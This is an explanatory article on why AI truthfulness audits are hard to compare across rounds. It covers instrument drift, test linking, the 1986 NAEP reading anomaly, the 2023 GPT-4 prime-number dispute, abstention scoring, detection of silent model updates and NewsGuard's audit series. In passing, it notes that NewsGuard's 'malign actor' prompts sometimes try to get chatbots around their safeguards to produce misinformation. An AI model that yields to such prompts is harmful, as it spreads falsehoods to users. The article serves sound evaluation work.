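# Comparing AI truthfulness across model versions when the measuring instrument drifts

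## How a repeated truthfulness audit works and what can change between rounds

A truthfulness audit gives AI systems factual questions or false claims and scores whether their answers are true. News organisations, companies and researchers run such audits on chatbots, and many repeat them monthly or yearly to see whether the systems are becoming more reliable. Each dated run is called a *round*. The public usually sees one percentage per round and the difference between the latest two.

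That difference is hard to interpret because other things change along with the chatbots. Auditors write new questions, and different people or software score the answers. The available evidence also changes, since a claim that nobody had debunked in spring may have a dozen fact-checks by autumn. In 2025, an audit by the news-rating company NewsGuard found that chatbots repeated more falsehoods than a year earlier, while a BBC audit found that AI assistants had improved at answering questions about the news. Both may be right, since they tested different things, but the percentages alone are not enough to tell.

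### One false claim, from choice to percentage

In a hypothetical example, an auditor sees a claim spreading online that a health ministry has secretly withdrawn a measles vaccine after a series of deaths. The auditor checks the claim against the ministry's records and writes down why it is false and on what date. The auditor then writes prompts about it. One might ask whether the ministry has withdrawn the vaccine, another might assume it has and ask why the ministry hid the deaths, and a third might request a social media post announcing the withdrawal. The claim and all its prompts make up one *item*.

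The auditor enters each prompt in a fresh session and saves the answer. Small choices can affect the answer, such as whether web search is on and whether the account is free or paid. Many chatbots are live products, and the company may change parts of them without announcing it. Some developers also offer *snapshots*, which are fixed, dated versions of a model, so an auditor who tests one at least knows which version answered.

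Next a scorer checks the saved answer against written rules. The scorer may be a person or an *AI judge*, a language model that scores other systems' answers. The scorer records a repeated falsehood if the answer describes the withdrawal as fact, a refutation if it denies the withdrawal, and a *non-response* if the chatbot declines to answer or says it does not know. The *false-claim rate* is the share of all responses, including non-responses, that repeat a falsehood.

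Suppose the audit covers 60 claims with three prompts each, and 36 of the 180 responses repeat a falsehood, a false-claim rate of 20%. A year later the auditors test the current version of the same chatbot on 60 new claims, and 63 of 180 responses repeat a falsehood. The rate is now 35%, an increase of 15 percentage points. Has the chatbot become less truthful?

### The parts of an observed change

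The items, prompts, scoring rules and scorers together form the *instrument*: everything that turns a system's behaviour into a score. *Instrument drift* is a change in the instrument between rounds that can move scores when the system has not changed. With the news and plain luck added, the observed change is a sum of five parts:

$$\text{observed change} = \text{system} + \text{items} + \text{news} + \text{scoring} + \text{chance}$$

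To give the parts an exact meaning, let $F(s, i, n, r)$ be the false-claim rate one would expect on average when system $s$ answers items $i$, the news is in state $n$, and scorers $r$ mark the answers. Start from the second round, where everything is new, and put the old system in place of the new one:

$$\text{system part} = F(s_2, i_2, n_2, r_2) - F(s_1, i_2, n_2, r_2)$$

The next step is to swap the old items back in, then last year's news, then last year's scorers. The fourth swap restores the conditions of the first round, so the four differences add up exactly to the change in the expected rate. Chance accounts for the remaining gap between the expected rate and the rate the auditors got, since a chatbot can answer the same prompt differently on two tries and the chosen claims are only some of those in circulation.

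The order of the swaps can matter. If the new chatbot is weak mainly on breaking news, the part of the change attributed to the system will look larger when measured with fresh claims than with old myths. The finding that the chatbot got worse is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the kind of claims tested.

Auditors can carry out some of these swaps. They can run the old snapshot on the new items, if the developer still offers it, and have the new scorers mark last year's saved answers. But if a chatbot searches the live web, they cannot recreate the news it would have found last year.

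With only the two averages, 20% and 35%, all of the following histories remain possible. The numbers are invented and stand for percentage points.

| What happened | System | Items | News | Scoring | Chance | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot got worse | +15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +15 |
| The new claims were harder | 0 | +15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +15 |
| The chatbot got slightly worse and the scorers stricter | +4 | 0 | +2 | +5 | +4 | +15 |
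| The chatbot improved, but other changes hid it | −5 | +8 | +6 | +3 | +3 | +15 |

The auditors have one equation with five unknowns. A larger audit would not solve this, because more items and responses reduce only the variation due to chance. With ten thousand new claims, the auditors could measure the 15-point difference very precisely and still not know whether the chatbot had improved.

### Putting two rounds on one scale

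Specialists in educational testing have long faced the same problem with pupils and exams, and most of the vocabulary comes from them. They separate a test-taker's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Here, an AI system's *ability* means its general tendency to answer truthfully, which auditors have to infer from its answers. *Difficulty* is how hard an item is to answer truthfully, placed on the same scale as ability. Mazzeo and von Davier, in *Review of the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) Test Design*, a study of a large international school test, describe difficulty as a measure of how likely a correct answer is at a given level of proficiency.

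A change in the mix of myths and hoaxes alone can produce the whole 15-point rise. Suppose the chatbot doesn't change, and in both years it repeats an old, well-debunked myth 10% of the time and a fresh, plausible hoax 40% of the time. If the first round has 40 myths and 20 hoaxes, the expected rate is 20%. If the second has 10 myths and 50 hoaxes, it is 35%.

*Linking* means putting scores from different item sets on one scale, and it requires something to stay the same across rounds. That can be an *anchor item*, which auditors repeat unchanged, or a *reference model*, an unchanged snapshot that they test in every round. Suppose last year's snapshot scored 20% last year and scores 33% on this year's items, while the new version of the chatbot scores 35%. Leaving chance aside, 13 points of the 15-point rise come from the test and its surroundings, and only 2 from the new version. *Equating*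 is the strict form of linking, which makes scores interchangeable, and it requires tests to be much more similar than they are in most audits.

A link also rests on the assumption of *measurement invariance*, which is that systems with the same underlying truthfulness get the same expected score in every round. Repeating an item word for word does not guarantee this. Kolen's *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP* gives an example from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), the US survey of what pupils know. Its science test included the same question about acid rain in 1978, 1982, 1986 and 1988. The question became easier, presumably because of news coverage of acid rain and not because pupils knew more science. Testing specialists call this *differential item functioning*, which means that an item is harder for one group or round than for another at equal underlying ability.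 If fact-checkers debunk a false claim between two rounds, an audit item about that claim could become easier in much the same way.

Scorers need the same scrutiny because they can differ in *severity*, which is how strict they are, apart from the quality of the answers. If a chatbot mentions "reports" of a vaccine withdrawal and adds that the ministry has not commented, a strict scorer will count that as repeating the claim and a lenient one will count it as a non-response. If 9 of the 180 answers are of this kind and the new scorers are strict on all of them where the old ones were lenient, the false-claim rate rises by 5 percentage points. Mazzeo and von Davier wanted PISA to put more resources into checking that scoring stayed equivalent over time.

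### The American reading scores of 1986

The main earlier example of this kind of false alarm also comes from NAEP. Educational Testing Service (ETS), which ran the survey in the 1980s, tested 9-, 13- and 17-year-olds in reading in 1984 and again in 1986. As Haertel recounts in *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments* (2016), the estimated performance of 17-year-olds fell so sharply that the drop was not credible. Estimated performance fell less for 9-year-olds and rose slightly for 13-year-olds.

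The education journalist Rothman (1988), in *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts*, reported why officials did not believe the drop. Scores for 13-year-olds and in other subjects looked normal, and test publishers and state officials had seen no similar fall in reading on their own tests. NAEP's staff checked the sampling, statistical procedures and types of questions, and even considered that some pupils had taken the test on the day the space shuttle Challenger exploded. They found no explanation and held back the results.

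Haertel points to changes in the questions' positions within the test booklets and in the other questions near them, since pupils may answer a question differently when it comes late or follows different material. Messick (1985), in *The 1986 NAEP Design*, had planned a single spring testing period for all three ages, where NAEP had previously tested at three points in the school year. According to Rothman (1988), in *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design*, a panel of experts that Haertel chaired found that the 1986 test came 22 days earlier than the 1984 one and had more background questions. The panel also suspected that the 1984 scores had been too high. Stricter graduation rules might have driven weaker students out of school for a time, which would have raised the average among the 17-year-olds who remained.

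One panelist, Jeanne Chall, who directed Harvard's reading laboratory, argued that the fall was real and that schools had caused it, in part by moving away from phonics in the early grades. Haertel replied that curricula do not change that fast. That is a good reason to doubt that schools caused so large a drop in two years, but the two sets of scores could not settle the matter. In *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988) ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. They could not rule out changes in the assessment process as a cause, and concluded that nobody could estimate their effect from the existing data.

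So in 1988 NAEP gave the 1984 test and the 1986 test to separate samples of students. Testing specialists call this a *bridge study*. Both groups come from the same population at the same time, so any difference between their results, beyond statistical variation, must come from the testing procedures. Haertel notes that the old procedure usually gets the smaller sample, which keeps the cost down.

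The analysis appeared in Zwick, Beaton and colleagues' *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (1990). According to Rothman's summary in *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (1990), it found that reading proficiency had declined slightly at all three ages between 1984 and 1986 and had returned to its 1984 level by 1988. The decline originally reported was steep, so the changes to the test probably accounted for most of it, but not all. Later accounts differ on how much the changes explain. Kolen attributes the decline to changes in procedure rather than any real change in reading. Zwick (1992), in *Statistical and Psychometric Issues in the Measurement of Educational Achievement Trends*, more cautiously attributes it "in part" to the order and context of the items. Haertel, writing in 2016, thought the reasons might never be fully understood.

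The first published scores for 13-year-olds had risen slightly, but the later analysis found a slight decline for them too. The changes to the test therefore seem to have raised scores for one age group and lowered them for the other two, so a single correction for everybody would have been wrong. A single correction could also be wrong in an AI audit if the new prompts suit one company's chatbot better than another's.

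The 1990 report advised, "When measuring change, do not change the measure." It also recommended that NAEP use new items for long-range trends only after they had appeared in two consecutive assessments. NAEP later kept one set of tests for trends and let another develop with the curriculum. According to NCES's *NAEP 1999 Long-Term Trend Technical Analysis Report* (2005), pupils received identical reading booklets in seven assessments from 1984 to 1999. Even so, Haertel reports that analysts had to treat three of the 195 reading items as new in 1994 because they appeared to be working differently from before.

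Auditors of chatbots can follow the advice only in part, because an audit of current falsehoods has to replace claims that soon go out of date. But they can also run this year's test on last year's snapshot, unchanged, for as long as its developer keeps it available. NAEP could not do this, because pupils who were 17 in 1984 were 21 by 1988.

### The order of work

In a careful comparison, auditors first specify which system the claim is about, what kind of question it covers, and what would count as worse. They then work out how large a difference chance alone could produce, since a change well inside that range needs no explanation. Next, they account for news events, which can make a question easier or harder even if its wording stays the same. They also link the rounds through anchor items (questions repeated in each round) or a reference model (an unchanged model tested in each round).

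The link needs its own test, because an anchor that has drifted will introduce error into every comparison that relies on it. Auditors should then check the scorers, whether people or AI judges, most simply by having this year's scorers mark a sample of last year's answers. Finally, they should word the result to match what the audit can support. Without a usable link, they can still report that chatbots repeated 35% of this year's claims and 20% of last year's, but they cannot conclude that the chatbots became less truthful.

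## Defining which system is compared and what counts as getting worse

The claim that chatbots have become less truthful can mean several things, and an audit that tests one of them may provide little evidence about the others. Gui (2026), in *When the Target Domain Changes*, argues that the validity of an English-language exam depends on what people conclude from its scores, so it can change. An exam can be good evidence that a student writes English well unaided, but weak evidence that she is ready for a university where students draft with AI. A false-claim rate can likewise support some conclusions and not others, so auditors should design the test around the exact claim they want to check.

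### Snapshot, live product and market average

The narrowest claim is about a snapshot. Auditors usually reach one through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send prompts straight to a model. A live product, such as the ChatGPT website, adds a *system prompt* (instructions that users don't see) and often web search, memory of earlier chats and automatic routing between models. If the product repeats more falsehoods than last year, a change in any of these may be the reason.

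For *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), Wang, Baumann and colleagues sent identical prompts to seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google through both the API and the chat website, within seconds of each other, between March and May 2026. The nine tests included TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API on average. For GPT 5.4 Thinking the gap was 4.6 points, about as large as the average difference between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4 in the API tests. On a test of social bias, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower on the website (90.8% to 93.9%).

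The companies do not disclose exactly which model runs behind each website, so part of the gap may come from different models under one name. When Wang and colleagues added publicly circulated system prompts to their API requests, the accuracy gap hardly changed. Auditors also cannot apply a standard correction, because the direction of the difference varies between models. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) found that ChatGPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than in the chat interface, while ChatGPT-5 behaved somewhat better. An auditor who tests last year's version one way and this year's the other way could therefore report a decline or an improvement caused entirely by the switch.

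The broadest claim is about the market. If $F_k$ is the false-claim rate of chatbot $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight in the average, then

$$\text{market average} = \sum_k w_k F_k$$

Suppose one chatbot repeats 10% of false claims and another repeats 40%, and neither changes. If the first accounts for 80% of use one year and 50% the next, the average weighted by use rises from 16% to 25%. An average that counts the two equally is 25% in both years. Both are reasonable summaries, but only the weighted average reflects what users encounter, and it rose although neither chatbot got worse. Adding a new chatbot to the panel between rounds can also shift the average when no chatbot has changed.

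### Same items or current topics

One way a version can be worse is by being less truthful than the last on the same items. To test this, auditors run both versions on those items in the same week, with the same settings, and shuffle the answers so that scorers don't know which version wrote which. Because the items, news and scoring are the same for both, only the system and chance can explain a difference.

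The other question is whether users now meet more falsehoods on current topics. Answering it requires fresh claims in every round and a test of the product as most people get it, including the default search setting. If the rumours in circulation have become more plausible, users may well meet more falsehoods even though the chatbot is unchanged. That increase is part of what auditors are now measuring, so they should no longer correct for a harder year of news. They still have to choose claims by the same procedure and score them with the same strictness, or they will mistake a change in their own methods for a change in what users encounter.

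The answers can easily conflict. A new version might repeat 15% of a shared set of false claims, down from 20% for the old version, and still repeat 35% of this year's hoaxes. The 35% also doesn't measure how often users get false answers overall, because most people rarely ask a chatbot about a hoax.

One audit can include items for both questions. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) put more than 12,000 prompts to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. They separated questions whose answers should not depend on the state of the election from questions whose answers events might affect. If answers to the first kind change, the model is the likely cause. They found both gradual drift and abrupt shifts, some matching announced updates and others with no known explanation.

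### Three rates from the same answers

Suppose scorers have sorted every response into repeated falsehoods, refutations and non-responses. Three different rates can then serve as the headline:

$$\text{false-claim rate} = \frac{\text{repeated}}{\text{repeated} + \text{refuted} + \text{non-responses}}$$

$$\text{false claims among answered prompts} = \frac{\text{repeated}}{\text{repeated} + \text{refuted}}$$

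$$\text{refutation rate} = \frac{\text{refuted}}{\text{repeated} + \text{refuted} + \text{non-responses}}$$

The false-claim rate is the share of prompts answered multiplied by the rate of false claims among those answers. It can therefore rise between two rounds that use the same prompts simply because the chatbot answers more often.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated falsehoods | 40 | 50 |
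| Refutations | 100 | 140 |
| Non-responses | 60 | 10 |
| False-claim rate | 20% | 25% |
| False claims among answered prompts | 28.6% | 26.3% |
| Refutation rate | 50% | 70% |

The new version looks worse on the false-claim rate and better on the other two measures. This problem arises in practice. In NewsGuard's 2025 audit, the false-claim rate rose while non-responses fell sharply.

Looking only at answered prompts can be misleading, because chatbots don't skip prompts at random. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), researchers trained models with different penalties for wrong answers, so that the models learned to decline some problems. The problems that one of these models declined were much harder than the full set. A model trained without the penalty got 33.6% of them right, compared with 88.5% overall.

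Measuring falsehoods only among answered prompts can make a more forthcoming version look worse than it is. Suppose an old version answers 100 easy prompts, repeating falsehoods in 10 of them, and declines 50 hard prompts. The new version does equally well on the easy prompts but also answers the hard ones, repeating falsehoods in 20 and refuting them in 30. The share of answers that repeat falsehoods doubles from 10% to 20%, although the new version is no worse on the prompts the old one answered. When both versions get the same prompts, auditors can avoid this problem by comparing them on the prompts both answered and reporting the rest separately.

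The best argument for counting a non-response as a failure is that the user asked about a false claim and left without a correction. A chatbot that refused every prompt would be useless, yet its false-claim rate would be zero. The argument against is that "I don't know" can be a truthful answer, and treating it as an error rewards guessing. Repeating a falsehood can also do more harm than refusing to answer, particularly on a medical question.

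Much of the disagreement is about how bad a falsehood is compared with a missed refutation. Auditors can make this explicit by giving one point for a refutation, zero for a non-response and a penalty of $\lambda$ points for a repeated falsehood. In the table, refutations rise by 20 percentage points and falsehoods by 5, so the score changes by $20 - 5\lambda$. The new version is better if $\lambda$ is below 4 and worse if it is above 4. If $p$ is the probability that an answer is right, answering beats declining when

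$$p - \lambda(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{that is, when } p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

So with a penalty of 4, a chatbot should answer only if it is more than 80% likely to be right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses an equivalent rule with an adjustable threshold. At its example threshold of 85%, the new version in the table would be worse.

The size of the penalty for wrong answers can change which model ranks first. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) rescores 2024 results from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o1-preview answered 42.7% correctly and 48.1% incorrectly, while Claude 3 Sonnet answered 5.7% correctly, 19.3% incorrectly and did not attempt the rest. Of the eight models, o1-preview ranks first with a penalty of 1 but fifth with a penalty of 2, where Claude 3 Sonnet ranks first. All eight score below zero under both penalties, so a system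 that never answered would rank above them.

Researchers have no settled convention for scoring abstentions. The prompts in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) include one that counts abstaining as incorrect and another that offers 0.75 points for "I don't know". *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), a benchmark on Arctic science, recommends reading accuracy among answered questions together with the abstention rate. For a truthfulness audit, the safest course is to publish the counts of correct answers, incorrect answers and abstentions, and to name the main measure before testing starts. It also helps to separate kinds of non-response. Declining to write a social media post announcing a fictitious vaccine withdrawal is arguably the right response, but declining to say whether the withdrawal happened is much less helpful.

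### Recording what was tested

In 2023 the software developer Willison (2023) complained that companies were changing models "in completely undocumented and mysterious ways every few months". Auditors can't prevent this, but they can record enough to narrow down what changed. For every response they should save:

- the date and time, and the model name and version shown
- the subscription tier and the account used
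- whether web search was available and whether the chatbot used it
- the country and language
- defaults such as memory, personalisation and reasoning mode, plus any published system prompt
- the full prompt and answer, with any links cited.

Which account an auditor uses matters because companies often roll out updates gradually. Mistral began moving free and paid accounts to a new chat system in phases on 14 September 2026, so two auditors could use the same product on the same day and get different systems. The subscription tier can also matter, and the BBC used different tiers in its two rounds.

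Auditors need to hold these settings fixed for a controlled comparison. Wang and colleagues used one network and one tier per company, turned off memory, and opened a fresh browser session for each run. They could not switch off Gemini's web search, so they asked it in the prompt not to search. This was a sensible compromise, but it made the prompt slightly different from what a user would type. If the claim is about ordinary use, auditors should leave the normal features on and record them.

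Auditors also need to ask each prompt more than once. If a chatbot has a 30% chance of repeating a certain falsehood, then with one try per round there is a 42% chance ($2 \times 0.3 \times 0.7$) that two rounds give different results even though the system hasn't changed. Five tries per round give a better estimate of how often the chatbot repeats the falsehood. If auditors count an item as failed whenever any answer is false, the number of tries must stay the same across rounds, because this chatbot would fail the item 30% of the time with one try and 83% of the time with five.

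Ideally the repeats fall on different days. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) queried five chatbot configurations twice a day for 30 days in September and October 2026. On five days in the week before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Opus 5 became noticeably more neutral and less confident. Nothing in the interface changed, and the model returned to normal on the release date. An auditor who tested it only on 15 and 16 September, two of those five days, would have mistaken the unusual behaviour for normal.

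### Detecting a silent update

Vasilyev also asked Claude Sonnet 5 each day when its training data ended. It usually answered January 2026, but on six days it answered August 2026. Its comments averaged 82.5 characters on those six days and 71.0 on the other 23. To see whether chance could explain this, Vasilyev used a *permutation test*, calculating the difference in length for all 475,020 ways of picking six days out of the 29. Fewer than one in 10,000 gave a gap as large as the real one. A model's statements about itself are unreliable, but here the stated date and the writing style changed together, which suggests that Anthropic was serving a different model or configuration under the same name.

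His results show that a service can change without notice to its users. They are not evidence that the chatbots became more or less truthful, because he asked them to judge government policies.

Auditors with API access can use cheaper and more sensitive tests. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next *token*, a word or piece of a word, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints, the addresses where companies serve particular models. They found 37 suspected changes over more than four months. Almost all were in models whose weights anyone can download, which users might expect to be stable. None of OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed a change. When the researchers asked four companies about earlier suspected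 changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, so it is hard to know how many of the 37 were false alarms.

For the many APIs that don't return probabilities, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts where two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied. Even with the randomness setting at its minimum, the model alternates between them. A tiny change to the model can break the tie, after which the same token appears every time. They monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed that one of these occurred when the provider redirected requests for an old Mistral model to an entirely different, newer one.

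A third method needs only ordinary text answers. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, repeatedly ask a model to pick from a short list, for example of letters, numbers or colours. Models have favourites, and the pattern of choices works as a fingerprint. As an invented example, suppose a model picks A, B and C 30, 15 and 5 times in spring, and 15, 15 and 20 times in autumn. If nothing had changed, the best estimate for each season would be 22.5, 15 and 12.5. The chi-squared statistic adds up the squared gaps, each divided by the expected count:

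$$\chi^2 = 2 \times \frac{7.5^2}{22.5} + 2 \times \frac{0^2}{15} + 2 \times \frac{7.5^2}{12.5} = 14$$

An unchanged model would produce a value this high about once in 1,100 comparisons. Miao and colleagues use five such prompts, collect 50 answers to each, and compare these with a stored set of 1,000 answers per prompt. For the four models whose costs they calculated, a test cost less than five US cents and was correct more than 99.5% of the time.

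None of these tests measures truthfulness. They can react to a trivial software change, and the method of Miao and colleagues cannot distinguish a new model from added web search or different hidden instructions. They are most useful as an alarm that something has changed. If the fingerprint changes during a round, the auditors should treat the answers before and after as coming from two systems and repeat some of the items. They should be similarly cautious when an AI judge is replaced by a new version.

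### When a company retires a snapshot

Once a company withdraws a snapshot, auditors can still rescore its saved answers but can't test it on new claims. The old name may keep working but lead to a different model, as happened at Together AI, and an auditor who relied on the name would then be comparing against the wrong model.

It is therefore worth running both the old and new versions on both the old and new items while both versions are available. Auditors can also include a model with downloadable weights and keep their own copy as a trusted reference for checking whether a company's API serves the same model, as in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025). They can use the copy to help determine whether the items have become harder, but not to find out how a retired commercial model would have answered them.

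### GPT-4 between March and June 2023

The best-known dispute about a model getting worse began in July 2023 with *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared two dated snapshots of OpenAI's GPT-4 on several tasks. One task asked the model to think step by step and then say whether a number was prime. In the first version of the study, all 500 numbers were prime. GPT-4 labelled 97.6% of them correctly in March and 2.4% in June, as Scientific American reported in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

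Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that such a test cannot show whether a model is doing the arithmetic or habitually saying yes. They tested GPT-4 on 500 composite numbers, all products of two primes with no small factors. The March snapshot nearly always called these prime as well, and the June snapshot nearly always called them composite. They concluded that both snapshots were guessing and that only the default guess had changed. They distinguished a model's *capability*, what it is able to do, from its *behaviour*, how it responds to a particular prompt. Companies regularly alter behaviour through further training.

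Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers in a revised version that October. Their counts give the following accuracy:

| | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 primes | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| 500 composites | 70.4% | 99.8% |
| All 1,000 numbers | 84.0% | 51.1% |

The score still depends heavily on the mix of primes and composites. Chen and colleagues drew the composites from the range 1,000 to 20,000, where only about 11% of numbers are prime. If a test used that mix and each snapshot kept the same accuracy on primes and on composites, the March snapshot would score about 73% and the June one about 89%. GPT-4 would seem to have improved, although always answering "composite" would also score about 89%.

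The March figure for composites looks much better than the one in Narayanan and Kapoor's test, probably because they used harder numbers. About two-thirds of the composites in this range are divisible by 2 or 5, which is obvious from the last digit, and Chen and colleagues found that the March snapshot recognised such numbers.

More than the default guess changed. The average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4 because the June snapshot did not follow the instruction to think step by step. That instruction had raised accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0% in March but made almost no difference in June. Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced the loss of step-by-step answers but argued that the March answers mostly just looked like reasoning, since they listed possible divisors without testing them. Chen and colleagues checked eight March answers by hand, judged the logic mostly sound, and found seven correct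 conclusions. Eight answers are too few to settle how often the reasoning was genuine.

A coding task in the same study shows how a scoring rule can hide an improvement. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered and passed the tests fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, largely because the June snapshot put formatting marks around its code. After the researchers removed the extra text, 52% of the March programs and 70% of the June programs passed.

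Chen and colleagues were right that the same prompts produced very different results three months later, which was a real problem for anyone who had built software around them. On the balanced set of numbers, the June snapshot did hardly better than a coin toss. But the fall from 97.6% to 2.4% mostly reflected a change in the model's default answer, as Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out. The study did not show that GPT-4 had lost an ability, and in a talk that October Narayanan and Kapoor argued that slightly different prompts could still elicit it. They could test both snapshots on composites because OpenAI still offered them, though at the time it kept snapshots for only a few months.

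If a truthfulness audit contains only false claims, a chatbot that denied everything would get a perfect score, just as one that always answered "prime" would on a test containing only primes. An update that made the chatbot more sceptical by default would look like an improvement. Auditors can guard against this by including true claims that sound like rumours and reporting how often each version wrongly denies them.

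## When every round uses new questions: the NewsGuard audits

NewsGuard's audits test chatbots only on false claims, and the company replaces all the claims in every round. Its analysts choose ten from a catalogue of falsehoods spreading online, on subjects such as politics, health and international affairs. According to NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor*, they write three prompts per claim: a neutral question about it ("innocent user"), a request for details worded as if the claim were true ("leading"), and an attempt to make the chatbot produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around its safeguards ("malign actor"). Each chatbot is given all 30 prompts. Analysts then mark every response as a repeated falsehood, a refutation or a non-response. If a response repeats the claim and only adds a warning to be careful, they count it as a repeated falsehood.

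NewsGuard (2024) ran the first round in July 2024 and collected 300 responses from ten chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok, Perplexity, Mistral's Le Chat, Inflection's Pi and You.com's assistant. Several later rounds added the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, which raised the total to 330 responses per round. The audits were monthly at first and quarterly by 2026. *Monthly AI Misinformation Monitor*, NewsGuard's page about the programme, presents the rounds as a benchmark over time. NewsGuard sells testing and data to AI companies, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but it publishes enough figures for outsiders to redo the arithmetic.

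### From August 2024 to August 2025

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) made the series widely known. It reported that the ten chatbots repeated false claims in 18% of responses in August 2024 and 35% a year later, while non-responses fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard attributed the change to live web search, saying that chatbots that used to decline, often because a topic was too recent for their training data, now answered using unreliable sources they treated as credible, including sites that Russian propagandists had set up for that purpose. The company concluded that the industry's promises of more reliable systems had not led to real progress.

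NewsGuard's figures can also be read more favourably, because the chatbots refuted false claims more often in August 2025 than a year earlier. *August 2024 -- AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2024) gives a refutation rate of 51%. In August 2025 there were no non-responses, so the 65% of responses that didn't repeat a false claim must have been refutations.

| Share of responses | August 2024 | August 2025 | Change in points |
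|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated falsehoods | 18% | 35% | +17 |
| Non-responses | 31% | 0% | −31 |
| Refutations | 51% | 65% | +14 |
| Falsehoods plus non-responses | 49% | 35% | −14 |
| Falsehoods among answered prompts | 26% | 35% | +9 |

So the chatbots repeated more falsehoods and refuted more of them. The non-response rate fell by 31 percentage points, while the rate of repeating falsehoods rose by 17 and the rate of refuting them rose by 14. These are net changes, because the two rounds used different claims and nobody can compare responses to the same prompt across rounds.

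NewsGuard also uses the term "fail rate" inconsistently. *AI False Claims Monitor* (Talbot and Olson, 2025), its report on the June 2025 round, defines the fail rate as the percentage of responses that contain a false claim or are non-responses. The August 2024 report used the same measure and described its 49% as an improvement on July's 59%. By that definition, the fail rate fell to 35% in August 2025. Yet the subheading of the press release (NewsGuard, 2025) was "New report ranks chatbots by performance as average fail rate doubles". Further down, the release does report the fall to 35%, calling the measure a "broader fail rate", and attributes the fall entirely to chatbots no longer refusing. A reader who had followed the monthly reports would have taken the subheading to mean that the usual measure had doubled, when it had fallen.

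NewsGuard still had a reasonable case for shifting attention to falsehoods. If a refutation earns one point and a falsehood loses $\lambda$ points, the score per 100 responses changes by $14 - 17\lambda$ between the two Augusts. The later round is worse if $\lambda$ is above about 0.8. So anyone who thinks a falsehood does at least as much harm as a refutation does good will agree with NewsGuard that the August 2025 results were worse. It is harder to say whether the chatbots themselves had become worse, because the ten claims were different.

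### The other rounds

The table below covers the first round, the June 2025 round, both August rounds, and the rounds for September to December 2024, March, April and July 2025, and January 2026. All figures except the number of chatbots are percentages, and the last column uses the June 2025 definition for every round.

| Round | Chatbots | Falsehoods | Non-responses | Refutations | Fail rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
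| July 2024 | 10 | 30.0 | 29.3 | 40.7 | 59.3 |
| August 2024 | 10 | 18 | 31 | 51 | 49 |
| September 2024 | 10 | 18.0 | 20.3 | 61.7 | 38.3 |
| October 2024 | 10 | 24.7 | 21.7 | 53.7 | 46.3 |
| November 2024 | 10 | 26.7 | 17.7 | 55.7 | 44.3 |
| December 2024 | 10 | 40.3 | 21.7 | 38.0 | 62.0 |
| March 2025 | 11 | 30.9 | 10.6 | 58.5 | 41.5 |
| April 2025 | 11 | 28.2 | 13.3 | 58.5 | 41.5 |
| June 2025 | 11 | 28.5 | 11.5 | 60.0 | 40.0 |
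| July 2025 | 11 | 20 | 5 | 75 | 25 |
| August 2025 | 10 | 35 | 0 | 65 | 35 |
| January 2026 | 11 | over 28 | – | – | – |

Two special editions don't belong in this series. In January 2025 NewsGuard ran the audit in seven languages and reported fail rates above 50% in Russian and Chinese. In May 2025 it tested claims from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, and found a fail rate of 24%. In May 2026 NewsGuard again tested 11 chatbots on ten new claims, but its announcement gives no percentage.

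The change in the false-claim rate depends heavily on which months are compared. The rate rose from 18% to 35% between August 2024 and August 2025, but fell from 30% to 20% between July 2024 and July 2025. It also fell from December 2024 to any later round. Between July and August 2025 alone, it rose by 15 points, almost as much as the 17-point rise over the year that NewsGuard reported on. Among the 11 rounds with full figures, August 2025 has the second-highest false-claim rate and the second-lowest fail rate.

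NewsGuard often attributed these monthly changes to the claims it tested and the news. It thought the September 2024 results were good because fact-checkers had widely debunked several of the claims, and it suggested that July 2025 looked better than June because there was less breaking news. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* explains that it tests claims in the month they spread, so each round depends heavily on that month's claims. If differences in the available claims can explain a 15-point drop in the fail rate between June and July 2025, they could also explain much of a 17-point rise in falsehoods between two Augusts.

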